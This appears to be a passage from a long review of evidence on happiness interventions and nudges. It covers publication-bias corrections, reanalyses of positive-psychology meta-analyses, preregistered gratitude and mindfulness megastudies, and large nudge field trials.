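White and colleagues object that the fail-safe N considers only whether an effect exists, not whether it is big enough to matter, and that it assumes the hidden studies found an average effect of zero. The second flaw can make a large N falsely reassuring. If 1,000 trials tested an exercise that does nothing, and journals published only the 25 that happened to show a significant benefit, the published trials would have an average Z of about 2.34 and a fail-safe N of about 1,240. That is more than the 975 trials actually missing, and about nine times the usual benchmark of 5k + 10. The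 formula fails because removing the luckiest results leaves the missing trials with a slightly negative average instead of zero.

Researchers still rely on the fail-safe N. Gkintoni and Vantarakis (2026), in *Toward Personalized Psychoeducational Interventions for Psychophysical Health*, pooled 53 studies of programmes that included mindfulness and positive psychology and found an average effect of g = 0.66. They reported a fail-safe N of 22,942 against a benchmark of 275 and called the finding "highly robust to the file-drawer problem". Their Egger's test was non-significant, with a slope of −0.18 and a standard error of 1.23, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.6 to 2.3. This interval barely excludes a slope as steep as the one in the example where journals suppressed every non-significant trial.

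Gkintoni and Vantarakis also classified the results of a wider set of 186 studies, counting 131 as positive, 51 as mixed, four as unclear and none as null. They took this as further evidence against publication bias, but it looks more like evidence for it. By their own estimates of the mean effect and its variation (τ² = 0.322), the true effect should be below zero in about 12% of settings, or some 22 of the 186 studies. Part of the discrepancy arises because a study needed only one significant primary outcome to count as positive. Still, the absence of null results among mostly modest-sized trials is hard to explain without some selection in what researchers report or journals accept.

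### Correcting for it

Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the plot is symmetrical, estimates the centre, then puts those studies back along with an invented mirror image of each. In a typical case, *Cognitive bias modification of interpretations for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis of training programmes for children and adolescents, found an average effect of g = 0.52 on positive interpretation, and Egger's test was significant. Trim-and-fill added seven studies and lowered the average to 0.36.

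Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen (2026), in *From happiness to meaning*, report similar corrections across positive psychology. All 15 meta-analyses they included had asymmetrical funnel plots, 11 of them significantly so by Egger's test, and trim-and-fill lowered the pooled effects by 22% on average. The true reduction could well be larger. Trim-and-fill assumes that the missing studies are those with the most unfavourable results. Journals more plausibly filter on significance, which also removes many mildly positive results, and trim-and-fill then usually corrects too little.

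PET-PEESE uses the Egger line to estimate the effect rather than just to test for asymmetry. PET, the precision-effect test, takes the line's value at a standard error of zero, which is the result expected from an infinitely large study. PEESE does the same with the squared standard error, so its curve flattens among the large studies. The rule in *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* is to use PEESE if PET's estimate is significantly above zero (in a one-tailed test at the 10% level) and PET otherwise.

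The rule makes sense in this example. If an exercise does nothing, the significant results average 2.34 standard errors at every sample size. Plotted against standard error, these averages lie on a straight line through zero, so PET correctly estimates no effect, while PEESE would give 0.18. If the true effect is 0.2, large trials reach significance fairly easily and the line curves. PEESE then gives 0.22, which is nearly right, while PET gives 0.05. But with only 14 published trials, PET's estimate would often fall short of significance, and the rule would then wrongly select PET.

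According to *Reducing the biases*, PET-PEESE correctly predicted that researchers would fail to replicate "ego depletion", the once-popular finding that exerting self-control uses it up. But its estimates are unstable when there are few studies. In the omega-3 analysis, the correction changed the sign of the estimates for two of the five outcomes, which the authors attributed to the method rather than to a real harm.

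A selection model describes the publication filter directly. The simplest version estimates both the mean effect and τ, along with how likely a non-significant result is to be published relative to a significant one. If it is a quarter as likely, as in the last column of the table, the model in effect counts each published null result about four times. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) includes a demonstration with 300 simulated studies, of which 182 survive publication bias. The model fitted to those 182 recovered the shape of the original 300, though with more uncertainty. Selection models assume that publication depends on the p-value, and they need some published null results. They also can't fully correct for p-hacking, which changes results rather than hiding them.

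Simulations haven't settled which correction is best. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) compared its new estimator with 11 others. PEESE was off by less than 0.05 on average in all three selection scenarios, but its 90% intervals contained the true value only 48%, 87% and 54% of the time. The new estimator did better, but that would be expected even if it were not superior. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) point out that people who propose a statistical method usually also design the simulations that test it, which gives them an incentive to choose flattering conditions. They built a prototype of a shared benchmark for publication-bias corrections, intended to rule out poor methods rather than name a winner. Until such a benchmark matures, it is sensible to run several corrections with different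 assumptions and see whether they agree.

### White, Uttl and Holder's reanalysis

In 2019 White and colleagues reexamined the two most cited meta-analyses of happiness exercises, one by Sin and Lyubomirsky and the other by Bolier and colleagues, and criticized them on several points.

- Sin and Lyubomirsky had averaged the studies without weighting them by size.
- Neither team had explained in enough detail how it calculated the effect sizes. This matters because many trials measured people before and after the exercise, and applying the ordinary formulas to test statistics from such designs can inflate the effect substantially. For trials that appeared in both meta-analyses, the two teams' effect sizes correlated only weakly.
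- Sin and Lyubomirsky had noticed an asymmetrical funnel plot but dismissed it on the strength of a fail-safe N. Bolier and colleagues had used trim-and-fill and another version of the fail-safe N, which White and colleagues consider better but outdated.
- Both teams had compared subgroups that were too small. Ten of Sin and Lyubomirsky's 12 subgroup analyses included a group with ten or fewer studies, which is a reason for caution about their comparisons between types of control group.

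White and colleagues first reanalysed the two teams' published effect sizes using random-effects weights, then extracted the data again from the original papers. Where a trial had several control groups, they chose the most neutral one. They relied mainly on scores after the intervention, because no trial with before-and-after measurements reported the correlations needed for a better calculation. They left out trials with too little data, some of which the earlier teams had entered as zero effects. The new effect sizes correlated between .78 and .88 with the old ones, so extraction errors explain little of what follows.

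They corrected for small-study effects at both stages with a limit meta-analysis. Like PET, this method estimates what an infinitely precise study would find, but it also allows for real variation between studies. The table gives their results as correlations, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Outcome | Original r | Reanalysis, weighted | Reanalysis, corrected | Re-extraction, weighted | Re-extraction, corrected |
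|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (Sin and Lyubomirsky) | .29 | .24 | .08 (.00 to .15) | .23 | .10 (−.01 to .20) |
| Depression (Sin and Lyubomirsky) | .31 | .25 | .04 (−.05 to .13) | .26 | −.03 (−.17 to .11) |
| Subjective wellbeing (Bolier) | .17 | .17 | .13 (.02 to .24) | .19 | .13 (.00 to .26) |
| Psychological wellbeing (Bolier) | .10 | .09 | .02 (−.04 to .08) | .15 | .02 (−.09 to .13) |
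| Depression (Bolier) | .11 | .10 | .02 (−.04 to .07) | .14 | .10 (.01 to .19) |

White and colleagues concluded that the exercises have a small effect on wellbeing, of about r = .10, or d = 0.2. This fits the estimates for subjective wellbeing and for Sin and Lyubomirsky's mixture of measures, but the estimates for psychological wellbeing are close to zero. For depression, three of the four corrected estimates are indistinguishable from zero. The fourth, from the re-extraction of Bolier's studies, rises from .10 to .15 when one outlier is removed, but they advise caution about that result because there are so few studies.

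Weighting the studies lowers Sin and Lyubomirsky's wellbeing estimate only from .29 to .24. Correcting for small-study effects with a limit meta-analysis lowers it from .24 to .08, so most of the reduction depends on that method being right. White and colleagues also used trim-and-fill, a cumulative meta-analysis and an average of the most precise 10% of studies, but they published only the limit results, saying that this method outperforms the alternatives. The other results would have been useful, given how much the results of simulation studies differ.

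The re-extracted wellbeing data allow a rough version of the check on the most precise studies. Among the 40 studies, the four with the most participants have an average effect of about r = .12. One of those four was not randomised, and replacing it with the next largest randomised study lowers the average to about .04. This check is crude, but it needs no assumptions about the shape of the funnel plot, and it supports the corrected estimates much more than the original estimate of .29.

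Individual studies also show larger effects in smaller samples. The effect was r = .72 for a forgiveness intervention with 12 participants and .69 for a mindfulness programme with 13. In a much larger trial, it was .08 for a gratitude exercise (208 people, including controls) and .03 for an optimism exercise (212 people). With 12 people, a result has to exceed about r = .58 to be significant, so if a study of that size had found the .10 that White and colleagues consider typical, its result would not have been significant.

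White and colleagues call their findings tentative because neither original meta-analysis was comprehensive. A simple database search found over 200 relevant studies, more than three times as many as the earlier teams had included. The re-extraction also has gaps. For instance, it has no usable wellbeing result from Seligman and colleagues' trial, which Sin and Lyubomirsky had included with a very small effect.

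Seven years later, reviewers still don't consistently apply the lesson. In *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions*, Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen (2026) acknowledge that publication bias has inflated the published effects, but their abstract gives the uncorrected range, d = 0.29 to 0.47. They also list Sin and Lyubomirsky's correlations of .29 and .31 as values of d, which understates the effects by about half. Akhter and colleagues repeat the error in their later review, but there they recommend the trim-and-fill estimates as a conservative benchmark. The mistake makes Sin and Lyubomirsky's wellbeing estimate look slightly smaller than Bolier's 0.34, which hides the discrepancy that prompted White and colleagues to reanalyse the data.

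### Whether small trials really work better

Small trials may have larger effects because they offer people more intensive help. A critic could therefore accept all of White and colleagues' numbers but reject their conclusion, since their correction treats those larger effects as a distortion. A therapist can give 12 people months of individual attention, while a trial with hundreds of participants usually relies on written instructions. The studies with the most extreme results fit this description. The forgiveness intervention was for incest survivors and the mindfulness programme was for people with traumatic brain injuries, whereas the large trial asked people to express gratitude or optimism. Sin and Lyubomirsky's finding that individual therapy had much larger effects than self-administered exercises also supports this explanation.

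If the critic is right, methods like PET can be badly wrong. In the *External anchors* simulations, PET-type corrections and uncorrected averages both missed the target by 0.2 to 1.0 when a study's size was related to its true effect. The corrections can also overestimate the effect. In another scenario, PET estimated 0.41 when the target was 0.20.

Small trials may also report larger effects because of their comparison groups. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions*, a meta-analysis of programmes for young people, found an effect on mindset of 0.53 in trials with waiting lists and 0.09 in trials that gave the control group another digital activity. For compassion, the effect was larger in trials with digital controls, but there were only two of these. If small trials use waiting lists more often, they will report larger effects even if journals publish everything. Those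 effects would still overstate the benefit of the exercise, because the extra benefit would come from attention and expectation.

Comparing studies of the same type of intervention should help separate these explanations, but too few are available. White and colleagues' table includes three studies of wellbeing therapy. On Ryff's scales of psychological wellbeing, the effects ranged from .40 to .63 with 16 people, from .01 to .22 with 20, and from −.21 to .04 with 111. This pattern is consistent with a small-study effect, but the two small studies treated psychiatric patients and the large one took place in schools. The studies of gratitude exercises show no clear trend. The smallest, with 44 people, had an effect of −.08, one with 65 people had effects of .27 to .42 on the participants' own ratings, and those with more than 130 people averaged between about .05 and .10.

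Some evidence also suggests that better-run studies don't always find smaller effects. *Positive changes in daily life?*, a meta-analysis of exercises that phones prompt people to do during the day, found no strong sign of publication bias, and studies with a lower risk of bias seemed to show stronger effects on positive mood. However, it had fewer than the ten studies its authors consider necessary for such comparisons.

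Both explanations probably account for part of the pattern, but differences in intensity seem too weak to explain all of it. In van Agteren and colleagues' much larger set of trials, programmes that lasted over a month had an average effect only 0.12 larger than programmes that lasted less than a week. Even if the critic is right that the large effects belong to intensive, guided programmes, an AI assistant that suggests a gratitude list in passing is offering something closer to what the large trials tested. Either way, the best estimate for a brief exercise that people do on their own is around d = 0.2 or less.

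The answer matters more for guided programmes, including any that an assistant might one day run over several weeks, and researchers could get it in several ways. They could code each trial in one of the larger datasets for number of sessions, amount of guidance, participants' initial distress and type of control group, then test whether sample size still predicts the effect. They could trace registered trials that never appeared in journals and compare their results with the published ones. A large trial of an intensive programme would be a more direct test. If its effect stayed as large as in the small trials, the critic would be right about that programme. Small trials would also be informative if journals agreed to publish them before anyone knew the results, because publication bias could not then explain a large effect.

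## Preregistered experiments and multi-country replications

Statistical corrections have to estimate what the missing trials would have shown. Another approach is to set most of the literature aside and rely on experiments that leave less room for p-hacking because the researchers fixed their plan in advance or tested many people. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, have reviewed happiness research this way twice. Large teams have also run new experiments on gratitude and mindfulness in many places at once.

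### The advice that journalists repeat

Folk and Dunn's first review appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2023. In Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, Dunn said the review began when a journalist asked her how rigorous the research behind popular happiness advice was, and she realised she didn't know. She and Folk googled phrases such as "how to be happy" and noted what the media stories they found recommended. The five most common suggestions were practising gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, meditating and spending time in nature. They then looked for every experiment that had tested how one of these affected subjective wellbeing in people without a clinical condition, and found 532, according to Nautilus' *Bummer* (2023).

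The reviewers judged the experiments on two criteria, preregistration and statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists and depends heavily on the number of participants. The review included 57 studies, according to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* (2023). Only a handful met both criteria, and meeting one was evidently enough for inclusion, since the 57 include exercise experiments that were not preregistered.

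Low statistical power makes researchers miss real effects and makes their positive results less trustworthy. Suppose half the exercises researchers test raise wellbeing by d = 0.2 and the other half do nothing. With 20 people per group, about 9% of trials of the useful exercises and 2.5% of trials of the useless ones will show a significant benefit, so roughly one in five apparent successes will be false. With 400 per group, those rates become 81% and 2.5%, and only about 3% of apparent successes will be false.

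Gratitude had the strongest support. Folk and Dunn found "reasonably solid evidence" that gratitude lists and letters improve mood, at least temporarily. The evidence for sociability was also fairly good. Two large, preregistered experiments found that talking to strangers lifts people's mood, and a third large experiment found the same. Folk and Dunn also found support for acting more extraverted, though they considered the research on sociability too sparse for strong conclusions.

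The evidence for the other three strategies, mindfulness, exercise and nature, was much weaker. Almost 95% of the experiments had too few participants. LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?* reports one preregistered experiment on mindfulness, which found no benefit, and eight with enough participants. In six of these eight, courses in mindfulness-based stress reduction made people happier. However, these courses usually include group discussion, so some of the benefit may have come from being with other people.

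Folk and Dunn found no preregistered experiments on exercise, but they did find 12 large ones. Five of the 12 showed that people feel happier after a single session, but only compared with dull activities such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary on bookbinding. One found that exercising over a longer period helped, while five others, with programmes lasting two weeks to a year, found no benefit. These results make Wilkie and colleagues' pooled effect of 0.42 for exercise look less secure, especially as their 33 exercise groups averaged only 54 people each. Four large experiments on nature had favourable results, but none was preregistered, and the hopes of participants or researchers may have influenced the results.

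Dunn said that these strategies aren't snake oil and that anyone who enjoys a morning run should keep running. She objects that people are given the advice with more confidence than the evidence supports. She thinks this does some harm, because a parent with several jobs may spend her only 20 free minutes on a Tuesday on something that doesn't help, and someone who meditates without result may decide that nothing will make her happier.

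### Preregistered experiments only

For their second review, in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Folk and Dunn included only preregistered experiments but considered any strategy for becoming happier. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* reports that 48 papers qualified. NZ Herald's *The science of happiness* counts 65 studies, presumably because some papers contain several. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science and has campaigned for more rigorous methods, was surprised that there were so many.

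Two experiments again found benefits from expressing gratitude. In one, hundreds of parents wrote either a gratitude letter or an account of their week, and the letter writers were in a better mood. In the other, more than 900 undergraduates either listed their daily activities or expressed gratitude by letter, text or social media. Those who expressed gratitude were happier and more satisfied with life the next day. Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts.

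Three preregistered studies supported being more sociable. In one, researchers asked 71 adults to be "bold, talkative, outgoing, active and assertive" for a week and another 76 to be quiet and modest. The first group reported better moods, although natural introverts benefited less. This is encouraging for an assistant that might suggest more social contact, but the instruction was far more demanding than "call a friend", and acting boldly for a week differs from spending an evening with people one already knows.

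Some of the best-supported ways to make people happier are not available to a chatbot. Giving money to people in need raised their life satisfaction, and workplace naps helped too. Spending money on others also seemed to make the spender happier.

In a preregistered experiment on random acts of kindness, researchers asked people to be kind to others, to be kind to themselves or just to list what they did each day. After four weeks, kindness to others had made no difference to wellbeing. *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments* found small, consistent benefits of helpful behaviour across two meta-analyses, but the meta-analyses covered more than random acts of kindness, so the results don't strictly conflict. Folk and Dunn also found no clear benefit from volunteering or meditation, though they had only two preregistered studies of meditation and found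 no preregistered studies of exercise or nature.

Research on smiling shows how much the effect of an exercise can depend on its details. In 1988, 92 students rated cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which forces a kind of grin, or in their lips. Those with the grin found the cartoons slightly funnier. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people, the effect disappeared. A later project in 19 countries, with nearly 4,000 people, again found no effect from the pen, but people who copied a picture of a smiling person did feel happier. Even participants who didn't believe smiling would work felt happier, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a demand effect.

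Most of the benefits in the preregistered experiments were small. Dunn compared them to a diet on which people lose about four pounds. She attributed the small size partly to preregistration, which stops researchers from massaging the data to get bigger numbers.

One reason for some caution is that Dunn has a stake in several of the strategies that came out well. Her CV (Dunn, 2024) lists many papers on the happiness people get from spending on others, as well as work on casual social contact and redistributing wealth. She and Folk had little room to favour these topics, since outsiders can check whether an experiment was preregistered, but they still had to judge how convincing mixed results were.

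### Objections to the criteria

Several researchers thought Folk and Dunn used the wrong standards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people*, Geoffrey Bird, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, said that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good", and that a good study without it is still good. He added that researchers have ways to combine small studies, so the first review gave no cause for concern. Peter Malinowski, who studies meditation and teaches Buddhism, agreed that meta-analysis can partly make up for low power and missing preregistration. He also said that because standards keep changing, no question will ever be settled by the latest one.

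Bird is right that preregistration guarantees little by itself. It doesn't fix a weak comparison group or stop people in a gratitude experiment from guessing its purpose. Researchers can also depart from their plans, which aren't binding, as TIME notes, though reviewers can compare a paper with its plan.

His claim about combining small studies is true only if the published studies are a fair sample, and publication bias often means they aren't. Preregistration helps because it leaves a public record that a trial existed. Bruce Hood, a psychologist at Bristol, argued for the review on these grounds, saying that the weaknesses of the older studies leave them open to publication bias and that recommendations should stay tentative for now.

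The older literature on gratitude has held up better than a sceptic might have expected. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (2025) pooled 145 papers covering 24,804 people in 28 countries and found an average effect of g = 0.19, which is within the range of effects in the gratitude megastudy described below. So Bird may be right about gratitude, but it took a large new experiment to show it, and most other exercises haven't been tested in one.

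Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised a different objection, telling Knowable Magazine that the criteria throw "lots of babies out with the bathwater". He considers it obvious that meditation training reduces anxiety and depression. But much of that evidence comes from people with psychological problems, whom Folk and Dunn deliberately excluded, so both sides could be right. The psychologist Til Wykes made the same distinction in her comments to the Science Media Centre. An AI assistant would find the distinction hard to apply because it often can't tell which of the two groups a user belongs to.

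A year later, Puterman, Zieff and Stoner (2024) replied formally in *Strength of evidence for five happiness strategies*. They criticised the first review's concept of happiness, search terms and inclusion criteria, and called its conclusions "premature and misleading". They also noted that Folk and Dunn had not registered the review itself. Readers therefore can't rule out that Folk and Dunn adjusted their criteria along the way, which is awkward for a paper about the value of preregistration. Folk and Dunn published a response in the same journal. They had concluded that few large or preregistered experiments exist, which would still hold if they had missed a fair number of studies. The criticism would be more damaging if they had concluded that the strategies don't work.

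### The gratitude megastudy

A megastudy is one very large experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same outcomes, which avoids the usual problem of comparing trials with different questionnaires and control groups. Coles, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*, ran one with 10,696 people in 34 countries. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *AF002*, an early call for collaborators, envisaged a single 30-minute session online. Jones (2026), in *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions*, describes the six practices:

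- writing and sending a message to someone the person was grateful to;
- writing such a letter without sending it;
- writing a letter of thanks to God or another higher power;
- listing five things to be grateful for;
- listing five good things from the day before and imagining life without them;
- Naikan reflection, a practice of thinking about recent events in terms of what one received, what one gave and how one could have helped more.

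People in the three control groups answered a questionnaire, wrote about a past event or wrote about interesting things that had happened recently. Everyone rated their mood and outlook immediately afterwards.

On average, gratitude raised positive affect (pleasant feelings) by d = 0.37 but life satisfaction by only 0.12. (An earlier preprint of the paper gave 0.36 and 0.11, based on 10,772 people.) The effects varied between countries, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.10 to 0.19 depending on the outcome. The table shows the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of countries, for the smallest and largest τ.

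| Outcome | Average d | Range if τ = 0.10 | Range if τ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.57 | 0.00 to 0.74 |
| Negative affect | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.02 | −0.59 to 0.15 |
| Optimism | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 | −0.13 to 0.61 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 | −0.25 to 0.49 |
| Envy | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.04 | −0.53 to 0.21 |
| Indebtedness | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | −0.22 to 0.52 |

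Coles and colleagues conclude that someone who introduces a gratitude practice in a randomly chosen country can expect it to improve positive affect but none of the other outcomes. The ranges in the table help explain why. With an average effect of 0.12 on life satisfaction, the true effect would be positive in about 74% to 88% of countries. But it would often be tiny, and a company that launched a gratitude feature in one new country couldn't be confident that users there would become any more satisfied with their lives.

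According to Jones, the practices had a large effect in Mexico and almost none in Norway, but the results for individual countries are imprecise. If the countries contributed equally, each had about 315 participants. With two thirds of them in the gratitude groups, the standard error for one country would be about 0.12, so the true effect in Norway could easily be a modest benefit. Coles and colleagues also explored explanations for the differences between countries, including religiosity and how strictly a society enforces its norms. These explanations are tentative because the researchers compared 12 cultural differences across only 34 countries.

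The choice of practice mattered less than the country. Sending a message worked best and listing five things worked least well, but the standard deviation between practices was at most 0.08. The assistant suggested a list to the user with the awful week, so a message might have helped her slightly more. Paulo Boggio, a Brazilian psychologist and one of the researchers, thinks the message worked best because it involved contact with another person. He may be right, and his explanation would fit the evidence on sociability. But none of the control groups sent anyone an ordinary friendly message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gratitude from the effect of getting in touch.

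The timing limits what the results mean for people's lives. Participants rated their lives minutes after writing a list, before anything in them had changed, so the higher ratings probably reflect a better mood, or the good things now on their minds, and could fade quickly. At 0.12, the effect on life satisfaction is also smaller than the average demand effect of 0.21 in the meta-analysis described earlier, and amounts to about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect on positive affect is harder to attribute to demand. Coles and colleagues count greater indebtedness among the expected improvements, but some people dislike feeling that they owe someone, and a gratitude exercise could have both good and bad effects on them.

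### Mindfulness at 37 sites

Sparacio, IJzerman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-administered mindfulness interventions reduce stress in a large, randomized controlled multi-site study*, tested a single recording with no course or group, which is closer to what an app might offer. At 37 sites, 2,239 people listened on their phones for 15 minutes to one of four mindfulness exercises or to an extract from a novel or story, all read by the same meditation teacher. The extracts are a much better comparison than a waiting list, because the control group also spent 15 minutes sitting quietly and listening to the same voice.

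Participants then answered 20 questions about how tense or calm they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 4. The control group averaged 1.95, while the group that did a body scan, attending to each part of the body in turn, averaged 1.68 (d = 0.56). Mindful breathing, mindful walking and loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct warm feelings toward themselves and others, had effects between 0.45 and 0.48. Sparacio and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.20, yet they call these effects "rather small", perhaps because the body scan lowered the average by only 0.27 on a four-point scale. Few preregistered experiments in this field have found larger effects.

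The size of the effect depends a good deal on the story used for comparison. People who heard an extract from John le Carré's *Silverview* were more stressed afterwards (2.04) than those who heard Tolkien's *Smith of Wootton Major* (1.88), perhaps because a spy novel is less relaxing. The body scan would have an effect of about 0.75 compared with the le Carré listeners alone, and about 0.4 compared with the Tolkien listeners alone.

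When Sparacio and colleagues excluded the le Carré listeners from the control group, three of the four exercises still clearly beat it, but mindful walking did not. The Bayes factor for walking, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was 0.08, favouring no effect by about 12 to one. They suggest that the smaller control group had too little power, but too little data would normally leave the Bayes factor near 1. The walkers' average was also still 0.18 points lower than that of the remaining controls, a gap of about five standard errors in a simple comparison. Their statistical model allowed for differences between sites, which may explain the discrepancy, but the result for walking remains puzzling.

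The trial also provides little evidence about happiness. On a separate measure of how pleasant people felt, only mindful breathing clearly outperformed the stories. People who heard a meditation could easily guess that they were supposed to feel calmer, and Sparacio and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their answers. About 94% of participants were students, and the researchers excluded anyone who had meditated in the past six months or had a history of mental illness. An assistant has good evidence for offering a tense student a 15-minute body scan before an exam, but promising that meditation will make her happier in general would go well beyond this experiment.

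### The Global Happiness Megastudy

Folk and Dunn are now leading an attempt to produce the evidence they found missing. Positive News' *What's the true secret to happiness?* describes the plan for the Global Happiness Megastudy, in which researchers will randomly assign 30,000 people around the world to one of 24 interventions and measure everyone's happiness in the same way. An expert panel helped choose interventions that are cheap and that people can do on their own, including weight training, acts of kindness and conversations with an AI chatbot. Dunn's group has also studied chatbot conversations in a separate trial.

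The megastudy isn't finished. When Positive News reported on it, the team was still looking for hundreds of research partners to recruit participants. The team does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026, and none of the four 2026 papers on Dunn's CV is about the megastudy.

If the team reaches its target and adds one group that does a control task, each group will have 1,200 people. The standard error of each comparison will be about 0.04, so the study could reliably detect an average effect of 0.12, the size of the gratitude megastudy's effect on life satisfaction. Ranking the interventions will be harder. Even if all 24 worked equally well, chance alone would typically put the best one about 0.11 ahead of the worst. Headlines about the best route to happiness will therefore warrant caution unless the winner's lead is considerably larger than that or it wins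 again in a new sample.

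## Large field trials of nudges and wellbeing programmes

The happiness experiments described so far recruited people who had agreed to do an exercise. Governments, employers and schools have run harder tests, on everyone who gets a letter, works at a site or sits in a class. The effects are usually smaller than in the studies that inspired these trials, and some outcomes have got worse. The largest body of evidence is on nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, such as defaults and reminders. Those trials mostly record what people did, which is less easily biased by their hopes than a happiness rating.

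### The average nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect on behaviour of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. They sorted nudges into three types. Information nudges change how people learn about their options, for instance by telling a household how its energy use compares with its neighbours'. Structure nudges rearrange the options, usually by making one of them the default. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend to do.

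Mertens and colleagues noticed that smaller studies reported larger effects. In the first version of their paper, they calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if publication bias were moderate and to 0.03 if it were severe. They thought their funnel plot only partly supported the severe scenario, so they kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They fitted many models that correct for publication bias, including selection models and PET-PEESE, to the same data and gave more weight to those that predicted the data best. The estimated average effect fell to 0.04. The table shows their estimates with 95% intervals. Many begin at exactly zero because the method assigns some probability to there being no average effect.

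| Nudges | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Any type, aimed at health | 0.31 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.19) |

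The paper's title is easy to misread, because the data for nudges overall fit an average effect of zero about as well as they fit some effect, and the most precise results favour an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect is much stronger for information nudges (34 to one) and assistance nudges (nine to one). An AI assistant mostly has these two types available. It can mention the benefits of gratitude or remind someone to go to bed, but it can't make an evening walk the default.

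Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, think both averages are useless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies behind the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and people ate more. The scientist who ran that study told them that it involved no nudge. (The number is also partly an artefact. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that everyone who cleaned their plate got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.8.)

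The largest effect of a reminder, 1.18, came from a trial of bedtime texts sent to teenagers. That figure covers only the 20 participants who were white and not Hispanic. The texts had no significant effect on sleep in the full group of 46, but the meta-analysis included only the subgroup result.

Maier and colleagues replied that the bedtime study is a good argument for pooling. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they combined its result with the results of other assistance nudges, giving it little weight because it came from 20 people. This reduced the estimated effect from 1.18 to 0.07. The lower estimate is surely a better forecast for the next bedtime reminder, though it depends on their corrected average being right. They also conceded that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title, because the true effects vary a lot. They estimate that 21.5% of the nudges in academic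 studies have effects above 0.3.

Replication Index objects to the correction for publication bias. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so if the centre is near zero, researchers must have obtained many negative results and hidden them. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, some work well and few backfire. The published data can't show which account is right. The criticism is fair, but the alternative estimate (d = 0.37) averages only the positive results, and someone deciding whether to introduce a new nudge doesn't know in advance that its result will be positive.

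Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, report that preregistered nudge studies have an average effect of 0.23, and that three further corrections of the Mertens data gave −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They are more worried about how much effects vary. After allowing for publication bias, they expect 95% of true effects to lie between −0.92 and 1.08. They compare this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average but might add 108 or take away 92. Even defaults sometimes backfire. In one study, people who were posted a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to book their own.

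### Complete records from two nudge units

All of these corrections are guesses about missing studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids this by using the records of every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies. Most of these trials had never been written up as papers. The analysis compares 126 randomised trials from the units, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals.

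In trials published in journals, the average nudge raised take-up (the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged) by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. In the nudge units' trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 points, a relative increase of 8%. That is roughly one extra person acting for every 70 nudged. Szaszi and colleagues note that the 8% fell to 6.4% when an invalid paper was excluded from the same analysis in a later study.

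DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by the academic trials' low statistical power, explains about 70% of the 7.3-point gap, or about five points. Most of the remainder comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics can send someone to talk to people in person, while a government agency usually has to send a letter.

Large field trials are better evidence than any statistical correction, and they support neither extreme in the dispute over the average effect of nudges. Nudges at scale work on average, but far less well than the published trials suggested. Most of the outcomes were one-off acts, such as enrolling in a programme or paying a bill. A reminder can get someone to fill in a form she was putting off, but a habit like regular exercise requires her to act repeatedly.

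### Paying people to go to the gym

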